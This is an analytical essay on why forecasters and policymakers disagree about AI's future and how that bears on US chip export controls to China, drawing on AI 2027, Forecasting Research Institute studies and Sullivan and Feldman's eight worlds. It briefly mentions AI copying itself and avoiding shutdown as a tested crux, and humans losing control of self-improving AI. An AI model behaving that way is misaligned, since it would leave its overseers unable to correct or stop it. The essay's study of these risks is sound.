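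Narayanan and Kapoor describe their dispute with *AI 2027* as one between two worldviews. Each is a tightly connected set of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence, and seems almost self-evident to the people who hold it. Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between the two would probably be incoherent, and they expect that if their own view is wrong, it is wrong as a whole.

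The two sides don't agree on what their main disagreement is. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* identifies recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself in a loop, as the biggest difference. It predicts that this will begin within two to ten years and overturn any argument about what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned the idea in their original essay because they think the limits on AI's power lie mostly in the world that has to use it.

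Another exchange shows how hard it can be to design a test. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution had never selected people for forecasting, so people were unlikely to be near the limit of how well it can be done. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and that those tools include AI. A contest between an AI and a team of forecasters would therefore not settle much until the two sides agreed which tools the team could use.

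Fogelin's diagnosis doesn't quite fit, though, because the same evidence can bear on two very different worldviews. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is therefore a crux for them too, though a weaker one. They also report some success with moderated conversations with people who hold other views, which they have had eight to ten times in a year.

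### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to test how far argument alone could narrow disagreement. The 22 participants disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, whom the researchers found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

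Over eight weeks, sceptics and concerned participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so they hadn't simply misunderstood each other.

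The researchers also asked for cruxes, as questions that would mostly be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to one of the top questions to close about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5%.

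Part of the reason is that a person who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% can't expect a test in 2030 to raise that to 10% on average, because anyone who expected that would give a higher figure today. Only a result that the person thinks unlikely could raise the estimate that much. The researchers similarly argue that people who had a question that could greatly reduce their disagreement would already disagree less.

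The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes tended to be about alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which take up much of the public debate, were weak cruxes for both groups.

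The two groups were closer on the distant future. Both thought AI would very probably surpass people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. In estimating these dates, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived.

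The experiment was small, and its groups differed in background as well as opinion. Most of the sceptics were generalists chosen for their forecasting accuracy, while the concerned participants were specialists from a community that already worried about AI. Both groups were forecasting catastrophe, not whether a lead in AI would give one state power over another. Still, the participants hardly changed their minds, even with more time, goodwill and help than officials negotiating a chip rule are likely to have.

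One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers' views could be conformity, but it could also be sensible because, as Aumann's theorem suggests, a well-informed colleague's change of mind is evidence that the colleague has seen something important.

### What nine months of news did

Track records have not yet shown whether superforecasters or experts deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions from a larger 2022 exercise with 169 participants. By mid-2025, the two groups had been about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress.

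The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the panel's first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Resolving every disagreement would therefore still leave policymakers with a wide range of possible futures.

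The panel's forecasts have since moved more than those of the people in the 2023 experiment did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 on how much AI will matter by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This halved the gap between the groups and left their forecasts nearly identical.

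On one measure, the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts did. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

This is modest evidence that people change their minds more in response to events than to arguments. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different questions and different participants, and group averages can converge while individuals remain far apart. Agreement that AI will be as important as electricity also does little to resolve disagreement about chips, because defenders of diffusion already believe it.

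The panel's next round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), came closer to measuring a crux. Experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and if it was rapid. The median expert gave 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, so a typical expert considers such a catastrophe five times as likely if progress is rapid, though still unlikely.

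That survey also shows that an agreed question can easily miss an important event. Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

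### Eleven points of agreement

In July 2025, people from both sides of the *AI 2027* dispute spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then helped five of them write a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which was published that November and lists eleven points of agreement.

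Several points of agreement depend on how both sides define "strong AGI": AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and so do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

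Five analysts, two of whom doubt that AI will improve rapidly in secret, all agreed that this would be dangerous. They expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but would not have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that today's AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own, and that developers should be more open and face independent audits. They also wanted governments to build the expertise to follow AI closely, and thought AI's spread through the economy was generally good.

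The statement leaves open whether a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan think developers would need a long process of feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace. *AI 2027* argues that automating AI research could be enough. The two sides also disagree about how well benchmark scores predict useful work. *AI 2027* argues that other ways of controlling AI will fail once AI is much more capable than people, which makes alignment far more urgent in its view than in Kapoor and Narayanan's.

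None of the eleven points concerns China or chips. Someone could accept all of them and support either restricting or spreading advanced AI, since a country can spread AI through its own economy while withholding chips from a rival.

Because the two sides agree about the near future, the events they both expect can't help anyone choose between their views. This matches the 2023 experiment, where questions that would be answered by 2030 explained little of the disagreement about 2100.

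Some of that agreement may no longer hold. All five authors thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. AI's mathematical results in 2026 have cast doubt on the second forecast. The *AI 2027* authors only narrowly accepted the first, and the forecasters among them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which they think would quickly lead to strong AGI. The two sides may therefore expect different things from 2027 and 2028. Writing those expectations down now would give them the near-term test they couldn't find at the workshop.

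### Eight worlds

In a January 2026 Foreign Affairs article, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman ask people to say which future their advice assumes, rather than trying to change their minds. They pose three questions. Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or level off for a long time with uneven abilities? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy for rivals to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or planning to imitate others and spread the results?

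Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Advice on restricting or spreading AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten export controls as far as anyone can enforce them |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect models, computing power and talent; share selectively with allies |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build resilience; chip controls may buy time |
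| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to block others or strengthen defences |
| Five | Limited | Hard | Racing | Keep controls to slow China, without hindering American sales elsewhere |
| Six | Limited | Hard | Not racing | Keep critical parts at home; give partners access |
| Seven | Limited | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems; controls help less and may do harm |
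| Eight | Limited | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

The advice on export controls reverses between World One and World Seven. In World One, a narrow lead could become permanent, so the United States should restrict every layer of the chip supply chain. In World Seven, China could quickly copy any American invention, so secrecy would achieve little. The United States might do better to publish or widely license safe versions of its systems so that other countries don't build on Chinese ones.

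China is racing in both worlds, so the reversal must come from one of the other two questions. Superintelligence is out of reach in World Five, as it is in World Seven, but catching up is hard in World Five, and Sullivan and Feldman still want export controls there. In World Three, superintelligence is possible but catching up is easy, and they support controls only with qualifications. Their advice on controls therefore depends at least as much on how easily China can catch up as on whether superintelligence is possible.

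This exposes another gap in Mark MacCarthy's Brookings commentary, which answers no to Sullivan and Feldman's question about superintelligence and concludes that controls should be looser. In their scheme, that answer alone could lead to World Five, where controls remain valuable. To reach World Seven, MacCarthy also has to show that China can catch up easily. His evidence about models built on Chinese chips bears on that, so it matters more to his argument than his title suggests.

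"Catching up" is still too broad. Sullivan and Feldman point out, in discussing World Three, that chip controls would be almost useless if China could make good chips of its own. If China caught up by stealing models or copying their answers, the controls could still buy time. The most useful question for chip policy is therefore whether China can get enough computing power without American help. Jensen Huang thinks it can, and Chris McGuire thinks it can't for some years. Neither position depends on a view about superintelligence. Of the candidates, this question comes closest to a double crux for the argument about chips.

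Asking experts won't easily settle whether the ability to develop frontier AI will stay with a few actors. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 46% of foreign policy experts expected it to remain with a few actors in 2035, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens. Few chose anything in between. Brandt and Segal think the two groups probably disagree about whether frontier AI will stay expensive or new methods and chips will make it cheap.

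Sullivan and Feldman suggest that policymakers choose the world they think most likely, prepare for the worst ones and favour policies that work in several. This is sensible, but Sullivan and Feldman don't assign probabilities to the worlds or say how likely World One must be before policymakers should follow the advice for that world. Two officials could fill in the table identically and still disagree about that threshold.

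### Answers that come too late

A crux is of little use to a government that has to act before anyone can resolve it. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) identify three cruxes and ask what would settle each. They would test whether current methods are enough for AGI by watching how models from training runs costing $10 billion or more handle truly new tasks, and whether takeoff will be fast by measuring how much AI research AI systems are doing. They doubt that anyone can settle how fast AI will transform the economy until much more capable systems exist, because today's evidence fits both fast and slow change.

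Most of the questions from the 2023 experiment will have answers in 2030. A ban on chipmaking machines imposed at the end of 2026 would begin to reduce China's chip production at about the same time. A government that waited for those answers before imposing the ban would see little effect until about 2034.

Waiting is much less risky for rented computing time, which a government can cut off in a day. The obstacle is serious for some policies and minor for others, and a government could reduce it by deciding in advance what it will do when the evidence arrives. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessment, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. But a trigger that only starts another review could waste the months it was meant to save. A trigger would be more useful if officials had already agreed which licences to suspend.

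### Policies that change the evidence

Export controls also affect some of the facts that people would use to judge them. CFR's *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* credits the controls with helping American firms build a seven-month lead over Chinese competitors. That lead can seem to confirm opposite views, since someone who thinks the controls work might say it would otherwise have been two months, while someone who thinks them useless might say it would have been seven anyway.

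Sullivan and Feldman accept that American policy can make catching up harder or easier, and that China's decision to race will depend partly on how hard it expects catching up to be. If Washington cut off chips because it believed China was racing, the cutoff could itself lead Beijing to race. American officials would then see China racing without learning whether their original belief had been correct.

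One remedy, which Sarma and colleagues recommend, is to ask conditional questions, so that each side forecasts the outcome under both policies. For example, a supporter and an opponent of chip sales could each predict the American lead in 2028 with and without the sales. Only one policy will happen, but if both sides make definite predictions, one side's forecast for that policy is likely to be further from the truth.

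Another option is to choose an indicator that export policy hardly affects, such as how much AI speeds up research inside American labs. But Sarma and colleagues note that the best data, such as internal productivity figures, belong to the labs, and METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows how much an outsider may have to leave out.

### Reasons to hide a crux

Double crux requires people to say what would change their position, which negotiators try not to reveal. If Washington announced that it would resume chip sales once Chinese models stayed at least a year behind American ones, Chinese labs would have a reason to hold back their best models until the chips arrived. If Nvidia named a level of Huawei production that would make it accept tighter controls, its opponents in Congress would keep quoting the figure. A Dutch minister who admitted that compensation would change the government's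 mind about the MATCH Act would weaken the government's claim that the issue is sovereignty.

Analysts outside the negotiations have less to lose, but they still have reputations and donors to protect. Privacy can help. Narayanan and Kapoor found that people asked basic questions more readily when they could edit a conversation before publishing it. Governments could go further by giving a neutral body sealed predictions to open on a fixed date. Other parties couldn't use the predictions against a government in this year's negotiations, but the predictions are meant to leave it open to embarrassment later if they prove wrong.

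A rival can also manipulate some indicators more easily than others. China can delay the release of a model for months without losing much. It would have much more trouble hiding that its factories were producing millions of good AI chips, because its own developers would be using them.

### Governments without a single belief

Asking what would change a government's position may be a mistake, because a government has no single set of beliefs. For example, three officials might decide by majority vote, each willing to deny chips to China only if they believe that AI takeoff will be fast and that armies can use a lead quickly.

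| | Fast takeoff? | Can armies use a lead quickly? | Deny chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most officials in a government can accept each reason for denying access to advanced AI while most also oppose denial, because each opponent rejects at least one of the reasons. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. An ally who asked such a government about its beliefs would predict the wrong policy, and an analyst who inferred its beliefs from the policy would get at least one wrong.

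Evidence can change policy without addressing everyone's crux, as long as it changes enough of the votes that decide the matter. Suppose 60 of 100 senators support a chip bill: 20 because they expect a fast takeoff, 25 because they worry about Chinese missiles, and 15 because they want to protect American toolmakers. If strong evidence showed that takeoff will be slow, the bill would lose 20 votes and fail, even though the other 40 supporters never cared about takeoff.

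Sullivan and Feldman want the National Security Council to test American policy against all eight worlds. The exercise could help find shared cruxes if each agency had to record separately which world it expected, because a single answer from the whole government would hide disagreements between agencies.

### One crux, several policies

People can agree about takeoff and still want opposite policies. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* contrasts two proposals that take superintelligence seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI to go rapidly from human level to superintelligence and thinks this would give a decisive advantage, perhaps by letting one country disable another's weapons. He wants the United States and its allies to get there first and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. *A Narrow Path*, a policy proposal, treats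 advanced AI as an extinction threat and calls for countries to develop it jointly under international oversight.

Aschenbrenner and *A Narrow Path* disagree about what a short lead means for cooperation. Aschenbrenner argues that if a three-month lead is enough to win, each country will be strongly tempted to break any agreement to slow down. *A Narrow Path* argues that one country racing alone could provoke the others to intervene, so only joint development would be stable. A faster takeoff strengthens both arguments.

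Simple arithmetic shows how far apart this can leave two people who are equally sure of a fast takeoff. Let a be the chance that racing ends with humans losing control of AI, and L the harm that would do. Let r be the chance that China keeps an agreement to slow down, and D the harm to America if China breaks it and wins. An agreement is then better than racing when

(1 − r) × D < a × L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 400 and L is 1,000. Someone who puts a at 20% should prefer an agreement if China is more than 50% likely to keep it. Someone who puts a at 2% should insist on 95%. (The formula assumes that America would win the race and that an agreement both sides kept would remove the danger, so it flatters both options.)

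Evidence about whether inspectors could detect a secret training run, or whether developers can keep control of AI that improves itself, would be more useful for resolving these two people's disagreement. News that takeoff is near won't resolve it and might even widen it, since the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks rapid progress makes a catastrophe much more likely.

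But their policies can overlap for a while. Sullivan and Feldman's advice for World One includes both the tightest possible export controls and a possible agreement with China on mutual restraint, though they expect it to be fragile. Someone who wants a pause may support a chip ban because it slows one side in the race, or because Washington could offer to lift it in exchange for inspections. That person could agree with Aschenbrenner about the ban now but oppose him if Beijing offered a deal.
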